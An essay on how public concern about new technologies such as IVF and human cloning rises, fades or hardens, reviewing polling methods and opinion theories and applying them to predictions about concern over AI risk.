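# How public concern about new technologies fades, and what that predicts for AI risk

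## What it means for public concern to fade, persist or harden

Public alarm about a new technology can fade or persist. In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg in the laboratory and place the embryo in the womb, once struck many people as an affront to nature. It is now ordinary medicine. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that 82% of Americans called it morally acceptable in a May 2024 poll. Human cloning, which means making a child who is a genetic copy of someone else, has not gained the same acceptance. It became a realistic possibility in 1997, when scientists in Britain announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. In 2001, 88% of Americans told Gallup that cloning humans was morally wrong, and 86% said the same in 2026.

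Familiarity may not end alarm about a new technology, though advocates often expect it to. *What Worries People about Future Science and Tech Innovations?*, a Scientific American commentary on surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, cautions against that expectation by setting the IVF and cloning cases side by side. People who had heard more about driverless cars tended to like them better, but nobody could tell whether that link would last.

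Many people now worry about artificial intelligence (AI), and many want governments to restrain it. How long that will continue depends partly on what AI does and partly on how opinion about technology generally changes. It also depends on what counts as worry, and reports of polls are often careless about this.

### Four things that polls measure

Concern is the share of people who say a technology worries them, whatever they want done about it. Opposition is the share who say it is wrong or should not be used. Salience is how high people rank the issue against others they care about. Support for safeguards is the share who want rules, reviews or limits that would make the technology safer without necessarily banning it.

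These can differ widely. In an invented example, a city introduces driverless buses and polls its residents in the first year and again in the sixth.

| Measure | Question | Year 1 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Do the buses worry you? | 50% | 50% |
| Opposition | Should the city stop running them? | 45% | 20% |
| Salience | Which two local issues matter most to you? (share naming the buses) | 12% | 3% |
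| Support for safeguards | Should each bus carry an attendant who can brake? | 60% | 80% |

Between the two polls, many residents came to need the buses for work, a few near misses kept them nervous, and rents doubled. One newspaper could report that the city has accepted the buses, another that residents are as worried as ever, and a third that demand for control is growing, each citing a correct number.

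Answers in real surveys are mixed in the same way. In the surveys behind the Scientific American commentary, 87% of Americans favored requiring every autonomous vehicle to have a human driver ready to take over. Someone who wants that rule may still be willing to ride in the car.

Salience is the hardest of the four to measure. The usual instrument, which George Gallup developed in the 1930s, is an open question: what is the most important problem facing the country today? Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that the answers mix two things, how much people care about an issue and how far conditions fall short of what they want. In the simplest version of Wlezien's model, a voter's score for an issue is

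score = b × |S − Q|

where b is the weight the voter gives the issue, S is what the voter wants and Q is what the voter is getting. The issue with the largest score is that voter's most important problem. Suppose a voter gives AI a weight of 0.2 and the cost of living 0.3, and the gaps are 5 and 3. AI scores 1.0, prices score 0.9, and AI comes first. If inflation then widens the second gap to 6, prices score 1.8 and AI drops to second place, although nothing about AI, or about the voter's view of it, has changed. A fall in salience is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped worrying.

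The wording of the question matters just as much. In September 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly gave members of a national panel one of four versions (*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, 2011). Of those asked for the country's most important problem today, 1% named global warming or the environment and 49% the economy or unemployment. Of those asked which problem would be the world's worst in the future if nobody acted to stop it, 25% named the environment and 10% the economy. The worst outcomes people fear from AI are also worldwide and mostly in the future, so the traditional question about the country's problems today probably understates how seriously people take them.

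Rating an issue also differs from ranking it, because a respondent can rate any number of issues as important without having to choose between them. This largely explains why 81% of American voters in Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* think it essential or important for presidential candidates to have a clear AI plan, while just 6% put AI among their top two issues in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

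### The courses concern can take

Fading means a lasting fall in concern or opposition, measured with comparable questions, so a single low reading does not qualify. Persistence means there has been no such fall, as with human cloning.

Concern hardens when it grows stronger, becomes more organized or attaches itself to people's political or moral identity, which can happen without any change in the percentage of people who are worried. Forty percent of a country might worry about a technology at both the start and the end of a decade, but politicians face a different problem if the worriers were scattered individuals at the start and one party's base by the end. Concern can also persist without dividing the parties, as it has with human cloning. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* found that acceptance of cloning is about equally low in both American parties. Concern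 about AI may be starting to divide by party, since 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called its risks very serious in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A gap in a single poll is only weak evidence of hardening, though. Stronger evidence would be a gap that widens over repeated polls, or worriers who become harder to persuade.

Concern can also revive after acceptance seemed settled. Birth control has ranked near the top of Gallup's list of morally acceptable practices for over a decade, but its acceptability fell to a record low of 83% in 2026. The acceptability of animal cloning also fell to a record low. These are one-year drops and may not last. Concern can also revive over a related question while the technology itself remains accepted. In February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that embryos count as children under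 state law, and clinics there stopped offering IVF until the legislature protected them. Americans still approved of IVF that spring, but they split almost evenly over destroying unused embryos.

People welcome some technologies at first and grow worried about them later, as happened with social media. Early enthusiasm therefore predicts long-run opinion no better than early alarm does.

The public sometimes wants less new regulation once government has supplied more, and more once government has cut back. Political scientists call this a thermostatic response. A fall in demand for rules may therefore mean that people think the rules are now in place, even though they are as worried as before. In *Beyond the Thermostat* (2018), Coggins, Stimson and colleagues built 66 measures of opinion on particular policies. They found the response on issues where the parties regularly take opposing sides,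 but not on nonpartisan issues or issues where opinion had changed in absolute terms.

### When two polls are comparable

Judging whether concern has faded, persisted or hardened requires comparing polls over time, but a difference between two polls may come from the polls themselves rather than from a change in opinion. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives the basic rule of repeating the same wording at a similar place in the questionnaire. Its examples show how much small changes in wording can change the results. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favored military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but 43% did when the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties". In 2005, 51% favored letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", while 44% favored letting them "assist terminally ill patients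 in committing suicide".

Answer options have a similar effect on responses. After the 2008 election, 58% of voters picked the economy from a list as the issue that decided their vote, but only 35% named it when given no list. Earlier questions also affect answers to later ones, as does the way the survey is conducted. When Pew moved from telephone to online interviews between about 2014 and 2020, trends shifted more on sensitive subjects, and on questions where people had been able to volunteer a "don't know", than on other questions.

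A difference between two polls can look like a change in public opinion when the polls used different questions. In April 2024, 70% of Americans said access to IVF was a good thing and 22% were unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans overwhelmingly say access to IVF is a good thing*. A month later, Gallup found that 82% considered IVF morally acceptable, and only 8% gave an answer other than "acceptable" or "wrong". The 12-point gap isn't evidence that acceptance rose in a month, because Pew asked about access and Gallup asked about morality.

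The people who are asked a question must also be comparable from one survey to the next. Before 2026, Pew asked about chatbot use only among people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, so comparisons with earlier years need an adjustment (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Sampling error also makes small changes hard to detect. The June 2026 survey of AI attitudes by Pew Research Center (2026) has a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 points. If the previous survey was about as precise, a difference of less than roughly 2.5 points between them could be chance.

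Timing is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. A poll taken in the weeks after an accident measures concern at a peak, and a series of polls that starts at a peak will nearly always appear to show concern fading.

A finding can hold even when some of the surveys behind it are not fully comparable. Pew's 2021 question on AI began by explaining what AI programs do, and later rounds dropped that explanation. But the big jump in concern, from 38% to 52%, came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in rounds that used the same wording and online format.

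### Changed minds and changed generations

Even a perfectly measured trend in public concern doesn't show whether individuals changed their minds or the makeup of the public changed. Firebaugh's *Where does social change come from?* points out that public opinion may change "because publics change", though people tend to assume it changes because opinions do.

Suppose older people make up half of a country's adults and 60% of them oppose a technology, while 20% of younger adults do. National opposition is 40%. Twenty years later, the older group has shrunk to a quarter of adults, and new adults share the younger group's views. Opposition is now 30%, although nobody has changed their mind. It would also have fallen to 30% if the groups had stayed the same size and opposition had dropped ten points in each. If opposition had instead risen ten points in each group while the older group shrank,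 the national figure would have stayed at 40%.

Something close to that last case appears in American answers to a survey question related to assisted dying. Downey (2026) found that the national decline came entirely from generational replacement. With generations held constant, the estimate had generally risen since 1990.

Researchers disagree about which process usually dominates. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* describes two rival accounts. In one, people form their answers on the spot from what opinion leaders are saying. In the other, people hold settled views, and public opinion changes only as new generations replace older ones. The balance seems to vary by subject. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, found that generational turnover plays a larger role on topics people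 find difficult to talk about.

Concern about AI could fade because individuals change their minds or because younger generations replace older ones. Individuals can change their minds within months, and change them back, while generational replacement takes decades. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of U.S. adults were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2026. Over that period, the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell among those aged 50 to 64. About a quarter of the under-30s in 2026 had been too young for the 2023 poll. If the share among the rest had stayed at 42%, about 94% of the newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited to produce the rise, so a good part of it almost certainly came from young adults changing their minds. If they keep that view as they age, generational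 replacement will tend to keep public concern from fading.

### Catastrophic AI risk and slow laws

Most polls on AI ask about its growing use in daily life, including in jobs and schools. Catastrophic AI risk is the narrower possibility that AI causes mass harm, escapes human control or threatens human survival. AI safety measures are safeguards such as required testing before release, independent review, a public authority's power to block a release, or a slowdown in development. People can favor all of these without thinking much about catastrophe, or expect catastrophe and do nothing about it. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, and nearly all of them left AI out of their top two issues.

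How long concern lasts matters because laws can take years to have an effect. A legislature has to draft and pass a testing requirement, an agency has to write the detailed rules, and companies may challenge them in court. Years can pass between the initial alarm and the first inspection, and at each step opponents can wait for public attention to move on. Attention can fade quickly. Just after the Uvalde school shooting in May 2022, 55% of American voters rated gun policy extremely important to their vote. Four months later, the figure was 17 points lower (Gallup, 2022). Congress had passed a new federal gun law in between, while attention was high. AI has not yet reached such a peak. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led the list.

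Lasting but quiet support may not be enough either. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found substantial demand for government action on AI's economic effects. But respondents became less willing to sign petitions when they were shown competing political arguments on the subject.

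### Whether concern should have faded

Normalization occurs when people come to treat a disputed technology as ordinary. Their acceptance does not show that the technology was right. *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998) makes this point in opposing cloning. Kass observed that people had "become accustomed" to IVF and surrogate pregnancy, and regarded this as a softening of moral judgment. He insisted that cloning must not be one more thing "to be fretted about for a while" and then approved. On this view, widespread disgust deserves a presumption in its favor. *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance* (McConnell and Kennett, 2016) quotes Kass as placing the whole burden of argument on those who would dismiss such disgust as timidity or superstition.

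Kass also conceded that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though he added that this was "not always for the better". The economist Bryan Caplan responded at Econlib (2009) by listing cases where acceptance was plainly an improvement, among them vaccination, dissection, religious toleration and interracial marriage. His list seriously weakens any strong presumption in favor of disgust. But he chose the examples knowing how they turned out, so they cannot show that accepting the next repellent thing would also be an improvement.

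Whether normalization is warranted depends on the evidence of actual harm, not on public opinion. By that standard, concern can fade when it should have lasted, or last long after the evidence has resolved it. The standard has limits. Kass's main objection to cloning was that it would turn children into manufactured things, and no record of healthy births could settle that. A clean safety record is also ambiguous where early concern led to strict safeguards, since the safeguards may be the reason for the record.

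## Theories of why concern rises and falls

Suppose an accident pushes concern about a technology to a peak, and concern then falls, quickly at first and more slowly later, toward some floor. A simple formula describes that curve:

C(t) = F + (C0 − F) × 0.5^(t/h)

C0 is the share of people worried at the peak, F is the floor, t is the time since the peak, and h is the half-life, the time it takes concern to fall halfway from its current level to the floor. With a peak of 70%, a floor of 40% and a half-life of 12 months, concern after two years is 40 + 30 × 0.25, or 47.5%.

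In the long run the floor matters far more than the half-life, but it is hard to estimate from early polls. In the example, concern is at 55% after one year. A floor of zero with a half-life of about 34 months would also give 55%. After two years the two curves are only about four points apart, too little for a pair of 1,000-person polls to detect reliably. After ten years concern is at 40% in the example and 6% with a floor of zero. If new accidents pushed concern back up to 70% every year, it would never drop below 55% on either curve.

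Theories of public concern disagree about what sets the floor, and some of them predict a different shape altogether.

### Attention runs out

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American attention to most domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. Then dramatic events alarm the public, and people become confident that someone can fix it soon. Next, people learn what a solution would cost. Often the arrangements that cause the problem also benefit millions, as cars cause smog but take people to work. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because they find it threatening, some get bored, and attention shifts to a newer problem. Finally, the issue gets less attention for a long period, with occasional revivals.

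Downs predicted that public concern would rise steeply, then fall gradually to a level somewhat above where it started. He expected it to stay higher partly because programs that governments create at the peak of concern tend to outlast it. The Office of Economic Opportunity, created during the "War on Poverty" of the 1960s, was still running programs after poverty had left the center of politics. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found a related pattern in American government, where agency reorganizations peaked during or just after the period of greatest public concern.

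Downs thought only some problems were likely to go through the cycle. These problems hurt a minority (usually under 15% of the population), arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and do not stay exciting. A problem that fits this description but holds the public's attention for many years would count against the theory. So would attention that rose and fell with actual conditions, because Downs thought most "crises" reflected the cycle rather than changes in those conditions.

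Downs used the environment as his own test case. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, reviewed a decade of polls and found that people had largely stopped mentioning pollution when asked to name the biggest problems, but that support for environmental protection had lasted. A later article from the institute said that concern about the environment had become universal. Downs was roughly right about salience, but his cycle is a poor guide to concern or to support for safeguards.

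### Dread and unfamiliarity

Downs's theory treats problems as largely interchangeable, whereas the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied why some hazards frighten people more than others. In this "psychometric" research, they asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether scientists understand the danger, and whether an accident could kill many people at once. They then used statistics to condense the ratings into a few dimensions, chiefly dread and unfamiliarity.

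One early study asked people to rate 30 hazards. They rated nuclear power at or near the worst extreme on every undesirable quality. They saw X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more voluntary, more familiar and much less dreadful. Their judgments of a hazard's risk closely followed how much they dreaded it and how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal.

On this account, people's fear of a technology depends more on their impression of how it could hurt them than on accident statistics. Years of use may change part of that impression by making the technology familiar, but they do little to make its worst possible accident seem smaller. Concern should therefore fall as a technology becomes familiar, but only to a floor that depends on dread. That floor should be low for X-rays and high for nuclear power.

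If people stopped fearing a technology while still thinking it could cause a catastrophe, that would be evidence against this theory. Slovic's group collected a large set of ratings in 1978–79 and got similar results in 1987, which suggests that impressions are fairly stable, but two sets nine years apart are too few to show how impressions change over time. Stable impressions also don't explain why the same hazard causes an uproar one year and almost no reaction the next.

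### Amplification

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain public uproars over risks. After an accident, scientists, agencies, journalists, activists and friends each pass on a version of what happened, stressing some parts and dropping others. People interpret what they hear using rules of thumb, their own values and conversations with people they trust. Some then boycott a product, sue a company or demand new rules. Others respond to these reactions, so the effects spread to other companies, industries and technologies.

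Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident led to stricter regulation, more public opposition and less use of reactors around the world. Kasperson and colleagues explained this by the accident's "signal value". People take a small accident in a system they think nobody fully understands as a sign that worse is coming, while a train wreck can kill many people without changing anyone's view of trains. The same process can also mute concern about a danger, and their examples were smoking and indoor radon, which drew little public interest.

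This predicts that concern will spike after each alarming event and that some of it will remain once the news coverage ends. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes some evidence for a lasting effect, from research by Frewer, Miles and Marsh on genetically modified food. When media coverage increased, people saw more risk and less benefit in the food. When coverage declined, the heightened sense of risk appeared to subside, but people continued to see less benefit for at least a year. Fear can also spread beyond the technology that prompted it. The Communication Initiative traces how doubts about the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine spread to other vaccines and then to medical authorities in general.

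A serious weakness of amplification as a theory is that it can accommodate almost any outcome, since it can explain growing concern as amplification and shrinking concern as attenuation. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges both critics who think the theory can't be tested and defenders who value it as a way of organizing evidence. An essay from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research center, asks whether amplification increases the risk itself or only the noise about it. The 1988 paper rejected the idea of a "true" risk that society distorts, but its opening puzzle concerns risks that experts consider minor, so it still uses the experts' estimates as the baseline.

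Some parts of the theory can still be tested. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response* examined 128 hazard events and concluded that amplification varied systematically with the characteristics of the risk and the event. The theory would be weakened if concern followed physical harm alone, regardless of media coverage, or if it always returned to its old level after a scare.

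### Who gains, and how fast institutions adapt

Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation, focused more on who gains and who loses. His article for the World Economic Forum, *Why do people resist new technologies?*, drew on a book covering 600 years of controversies. He argued that resistance grows when people expect a small group to get the benefits while almost everyone faces the risks. It also grows when the risks come soon and the benefits late, and when a technology replaces human abilities instead of extending them.

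This implies that resistance follows no fixed curve. It should fall when the gains spread, and it could last for centuries if they don't. Americans dismissed the first mobile phones, which cost $4,000 in 1983, as toys for the rich, but phones later brought banking and health services to many Africans. Juma's longest case is the Ottoman Empire, whose rulers opposed printing the Koran for nearly 400 years and relented only when print seemed to strengthen their own power. But that example concerns rulers' interests and provides little evidence about ordinary people's fears.

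It would count against Juma's theory if opposition faded while the gains stayed with a few, or continued after nearly everyone had shared in them. Human cloning poses a different problem for the theory, because Kass's objection to manufacturing children would apply however fairly society distributed the benefits.

The sociologist William Ogburn offered a different explanation in 1922, which he called cultural lag. Technology changes first, and laws and customs take time to adjust. Factory machines, for example, injured workers for decades before American states adopted compensation laws. If concern comes from this lag, it should rise as a technology spreads, stay high until laws and customs catch up, and then decline. Concern that disappeared before they caught up, or continued long afterward, would contradict this.

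Society's understanding may never catch up with a fast-moving technology. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, quotes the communication scholar Cees Hamelink's remark that by the time society understands one innovation, "a new gap has emerged". Orben also draws on the philosopher David Collingridge, who argued that early on, nobody can show what harm a technology will do, and once the harm is plain, so much of society depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. People may then get used to the harm because it is too expensive to remove, in which case concern would fade while the problem remained.

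### Do panic cycles assume that the fears were baseless?

Orben studies the repeated fear that new media harm children. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Similar claims followed about comic books, television, video games and social media. In Orben's account, the public becomes alarmed and politicians gain by taking up the cause, but they leave the search for answers to scientists. The scientists have little theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start almost from scratch. Before they can settle anything, a newer technology arrives and the public starts worrying about that instead.

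As a result, concern about each technology rises, then fades as concern about the next one begins. Orben found no case among these in which evidence had calmed the public. It would count against the theory if good research ended a public fear, or if concern about social media continued at full strength after the public had begun to worry about chatbots.

Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, drew a similar curve for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, but made a much stronger claim about it. In their "tech panic cycle", few people know about a new technology at first. Activists, threatened industries, politicians and journalists then spread fear until it peaks. The fear fades as people use the technology in ordinary life, and the alarmists move on to something newer. In May 2023 they placed generative AI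 in the rising stage and advised governments to hold off on laws aimed at generative AI until the last stage.

They largely assume what they need to prove. They call critics "alarmists" from the start and write that the critics' rhetoric "inevitably proves false". Their past cases are printed books, recorded sound and film, which most people now regard as harmless or better. They include no technology whose early critics turned out to be right, and such a technology would not fit their cycle. Their list can show that some fears fade and that some were silly, but not how often fears are silly, which anyone deciding whether to wait would need to know.

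Grady and Castro treat new evidence the same way. When a newspaper reported in 2023 that a man had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot, they objected that the report implied a causal link, and they compared it with nineteenth-century claims about novels. But those claims have no bearing on whether the chatbot contributed to his death, which only the facts of his case could settle.

Grady and Castro concede that fears that didn't come true don't prove there was no risk, because "society and markets often adapted". In one example from their history, American musicians feared that records would destroy their work, and in 1942 their union stopped its members from recording. It agreed to wind down the ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro also accept that age ratings for films have merit. If worry helped to produce these adjustments, waiting until the worry had passed might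 have prevented them.

This criticism applies less to Orben's version, though her use of the word "panic" invites it. Her cycle requires only that attention moves on before research settles a fear, which can happen whether the fear is right or wrong. She doubts that restricting technologies purely as a precaution is wise, but she accepts Collingridge's point that control may no longer be practical by the time there is proof. The two versions describe very similar curves but have led to nearly opposite worries about delay.

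### Demand for rules

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, expressed the thermostatic response as an equation:

R = P* − P

The demand for more policy, R, is P* − P, where P* is the amount of policy the public prefers and P is the amount it has. Suppose people want rules of strictness 7 on a ten-point scale and the current rules are at 2, so R is 5. A new law raises P to 6, and R falls to 1, although everyone is just as worried as before. If a disaster then raises P* to 9, R climbs back to 3. If the law had instead raised P to 8, R would have been −1 before the disaster, and people would have wanted looser rules.

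Wlezien tested the idea on American surveys that asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defense and on five social programs. When Congress appropriated more money, demand for further increases fell. Demand therefore rises and falls over time, moving in the opposite direction to policy. If demand kept rising after well-publicized new laws, that would be evidence against the model, unless P* had also risen. This exception makes the model harder to refute because nobody can observe P* directly. For defense, Wlezien estimated P* from a separate measure of how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union.

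The public must also have some idea of what the government has done. Wlezien expected a thermostatic response only where policy was clear and salient. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and the political scientist Stuart Soroka report that television and newspaper coverage gives people a good signal of which way policy is going. Coggins and colleagues think voters need even less information, because a voter who knows which party holds the White House can guess the direction of policy without following it.

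They illustrate this with two parties at 30 and 70 on a left-right scale and a public split into equal thirds: left of both parties, between them, and right of both. While the left party governs, only the left third wants the government to do more. When the right party takes over, the middle third also wants more, so the share rises from 33% to 67% even though nobody's ideal policy has changed.

### How a shared worry becomes partisan

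The guessing that Coggins and colleagues describe also helps explain how politicians can divide a public that agrees. While the parties say little about a technology, their supporters have no party line to follow. Once leaders on one side propose or ridicule a law, the news covers the fight, and voters who know little about the proposal judge it by its sponsor. Coggins and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama's health reform. The public saw it as decisively liberal, even though its central feature, a requirement to buy insurance, came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the plan overall resembled one that the Republican Mitt Romney had promoted in Massachusetts.

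If the parties take the same sides year after year, voters learn the positions without effort. Kasperson and colleagues add that partisans within the groups recruit others and escalate their rhetoric. The resulting loyalties harden concern because people interpret later news through them, even when the news conflicts with them.

The process can also reverse. Republicans once opposed Social Security, the American public pension, but stopped after it became popular. Some changes in opinion have little to do with the parties. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner) treats issues of cultural shift as a separate category, in which changing social values produce long-term trends. A partisan gap that opened among voters before any leaders took sides would suggest a cause other than leaders' cues.

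### Fading or persistence for AI

Panic-cycle accounts give the clearest prediction that concern about AI will fade, and by a lot, as people use the technology. They have had little support so far, since Americans were as concerned in 2026 as in 2023. But Grady and Castro gave no timetable, so the lack of a decline doesn't contradict their prediction. Downs's cycle predicts that AI will become less salient if it directly hurts only a minority and stops producing dramatic news. Widespread job losses would break the first condition, and rapid progress could keep the dramatic news coming. Cultural lag also suggests that concern will fade, but only if laws and habits catch up with a technology that keeps changing.

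The thermostatic model predicts that demand for further AI safety measures will drop after governments adopt some, but it makes no prediction about how worried people will be. If AI became a regular partisan issue, demand for rules would probably also rise and fall with which party holds the White House.

Under the psychometric account, chatbots may come to seem as ordinary as X-rays, while catastrophic AI risk, which scores high on dread almost by definition, continues to frighten people. The amplification account predicts that concern will persist as long as incidents continue, because people take even a minor failure as a warning of worse ones when they think nobody fully understands the system. Juma's argument also implies that concern will persist if the public sees a few companies collecting the gains while many workers face early losses. Party cues could sustain concern in one party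 after it has faded in the other.

How concern about AI changes depends largely on whether people experience AI as one technology or as a series of new ones. Someone who is used to a chatbot that drafts letters may not be used to a system that spends money or runs equipment on its own. If each generation of AI brings unfamiliar dangers, concern may return to a peak before it nears any floor. The theories' predictions would differ most clearly over a decade without serious accidents. If people used AI every day throughout that decade and remained as worried as they are now, the panic-cycle account would be very hard to defend.

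## Repeated polls on IVF and human cloning

IVF looks like an ideal case for the panic-cycle theories. In the usual telling, test-tube babies horrified Americans until July 1978, when Louise Brown, the first child conceived through IVF, was born healthy in England. Most Americans approved within weeks. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* presents this "yuck-to-yippee arc" as typical of public reactions to new technology, and predicts that most people will accept human cloning too once a healthy clone is born.

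The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns for limits on human genetic technologies, accuses some people of rewriting this history and says the first reaction to Louise Brown was joy and wonder. Both sides have a stake in the question because, if the public once felt about IVF as it now feels about cloning, opposition to cloning may be temporary. Otherwise, the acceptance of IVF is a poor guide to cloning.

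### Did opinion turn overnight?

The story of a sudden reversal depends on two polls. In *Pandora's Baby*, a review of the journalist Robin Marantz Henig's history of IVF, Weber reports that in 1969 more than half of American adults believed that IVF, artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood were "against God's will" and would "encourage promiscuity". The polling firm Louis Harris conducted that poll. Gallup conducted the second, in August 1978, and asked almost entirely different questions, though Weber attributes its result, 60%, to "the same poll".

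As Weber reports it, the 1969 result covers three practices together, two of which can involve a third person in a couple's reproduction. It also concerns religion and sexual morals. Someone could believe that IVF defied God's will and still want doctors to offer it to a childless couple.

Gallup's interviewers first told respondents that doctors in England had fertilized a woman's egg with her husband's sperm, and that the baby "was born like other babies". They then said that some people opposed the operation as "not natural", while others favored it because it would let a husband and wife have a child when they otherwise couldn't. *Gallup Brain* (Kiefer, 2003) reports that 60% favored it and 28% opposed it. Asked whether they would undergo the procedure themselves if they wanted a child and could not have one otherwise, 53% said they would and 36% said they would not. Gallup's wording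 set a vague objection against a concrete and sympathetic benefit, and did not mention discarded embryos, unmarried users or religious objections.

Harris interviewed 1,501 American women by telephone for Parents magazine the same weekend. It found that 52% approved of the procedure, 24% disapproved and 24% weren't sure, compared with 61%, 29% and 10% of women in Gallup's poll. Gallup's question included a reason for each side, which probably led many unsure people to pick a side.

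In Harris's other questions, support for IVF depended on who would receive it and when. Eighty-five percent of the women thought it should be available to married couples who couldn't otherwise have children, but only 22% would have offered it to single women with the same problem. Sixty-three percent wanted to prohibit it until further testing had shown its effect on birth defects, while 24% wanted it available at once. At least 48% of the women must therefore have wanted both IVF for married couples and a temporary ban on it.

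Answers varied so much in one weekend that the apparent swing between 1969 and 1978 could come entirely from differences in question wording. Opinion probably did become somewhat more favorable, because the birth of a healthy baby weakened one of the critics' main objections. But we can't tell how much it changed without answers to the same question from before and after the birth.

Much of the recorded alarm came from smaller groups. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972), a report to Congress that covered both IVF and cloning, said that the most vocal criticism came from biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers, and that there was not yet any concerted criticism from the public. It reprinted a 1971 article in which Kass asked whether IVF meant unethical experiments on the unborn. But the report also described a public reaction to each new advance that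 seemed "almost to border on real fear".

In 1978, Time quoted Leo Abse, a British member of Parliament, on "how far we play God", and the theologian Paul Ramsey, who called IVF immoral because nobody knew the risk to the child. It also quoted a rabbi who thought the parents were trying to obey the commandment to have children. According to The Conversation, the Browns received vicious hate mail. These reports show real hostility but don't measure what most people thought. The same is true of Reason's earlier examples, contraception and artificial insemination, where the evidence of horror consists largely of statements by clergy and officials.

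American pollsters have repeatedly changed how they ask about IVF since 1978. A 2013 Pew poll cited by The Conversation let people answer that IVF was not a moral issue, and nearly half did. Gallup first included IVF in its yearly list of moral questions in 2024.

| Date | Pollster | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Harris | Whether IVF, artificial insemination and surrogacy are against God's will | More than half said yes |
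| August 1978 | Gallup | "Not natural", or a way for a husband and wife to have a child | 60% favored it, 28% opposed it |
| August 1978 | Harris (women only) | Approval of the "test-tube" procedure | 52% approved, 24% disapproved |
| 2013 | Pew | Whether using IVF is morally wrong | 12% wrong, 46% not a moral issue |
| May 2024 | Gallup | Whether IVF is morally acceptable or wrong | 82% acceptable, 10% wrong |

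The Conversation compares the 28% who opposed IVF in 1978 with the 12% who called it wrong in 2013, and describes the difference as a significant decrease. Opposition very probably fell, but the size of the drop is uncertain because a person can oppose IVF as unnatural without thinking it morally wrong.

Some of the rise in approval may have come from younger generations replacing older ones rather than from people changing their minds. In Gallup's 1978 poll, 71% of adults under 30 favored IVF, compared with 47% of those aged 50 and over, almost all of whom had died by 2024. If adults in 2024 had favored IVF at the same rate as the under-30s of 1978, approval would have been 71%, halfway between the 60% of 1978 and the 82% of 2024. This is only a rough guide because the questions differed between the polls, but it suggests that generational replacement could account for a good deal of the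 change.

### One question for 20 years in Australia

Australian pollsters, unlike the American ones, kept asking the same question about IVF. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) analyzed 14 national surveys that Roy Morgan Research carried out between July 1981 and November 2001. In each survey, the pollsters asked roughly 1,000 people whether they approved of "the test-tube baby method or IVF program" for helping married couples who couldn't have children.

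In the first survey, 77% approved of IVF. Approval fell by eight points the next year but had reached 86% by late 2001. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that bad publicity about controversial parts of IVF, such as discarding excess embryos, caused the dip. They had no margins of error for the first two surveys, so the exact size of the dip is uncertain, but the recovery was slow. Approval averaged 74.8% across the surveys from July 1982 to January 1997, still below the first result, and 85.6% across those from October 2000 to November 2001.

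The Australian polls began amid national enthusiasm over a series of IVF births in 1981, so they can't show what people thought before there were any IVF babies. Approval was high at first, fell when people heard about the embryos, and then rose over many years. This differs from the story in which the public starts out horrified and gradually comes to accept IVF. Britain may have followed a similar order. *Looking into the Test Tube*, a history of IVF on British television, dates public fears to the embryology debates of the 1980s, after the happy coverage of 1978.

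The Australian surveys also asked about uses beyond the infertile married couple.

| Use | Approval in first survey | Approval in later survey |
|---|---|---|
| IVF for infertile married couples | 77% (1981) | 86% (2001) |
| Donating spare embryos to other couples | 45% (1982) | 65% (1993) |
| Surrogacy | 32% (1982, payment not mentioned) | 30% if commercial, 53% if altruistic (1993) |
| Donor sperm for single women | 18% (1993) | 38% (2000) |
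| Donor sperm for lesbian women | 7% (1993) | 31% (2000) |

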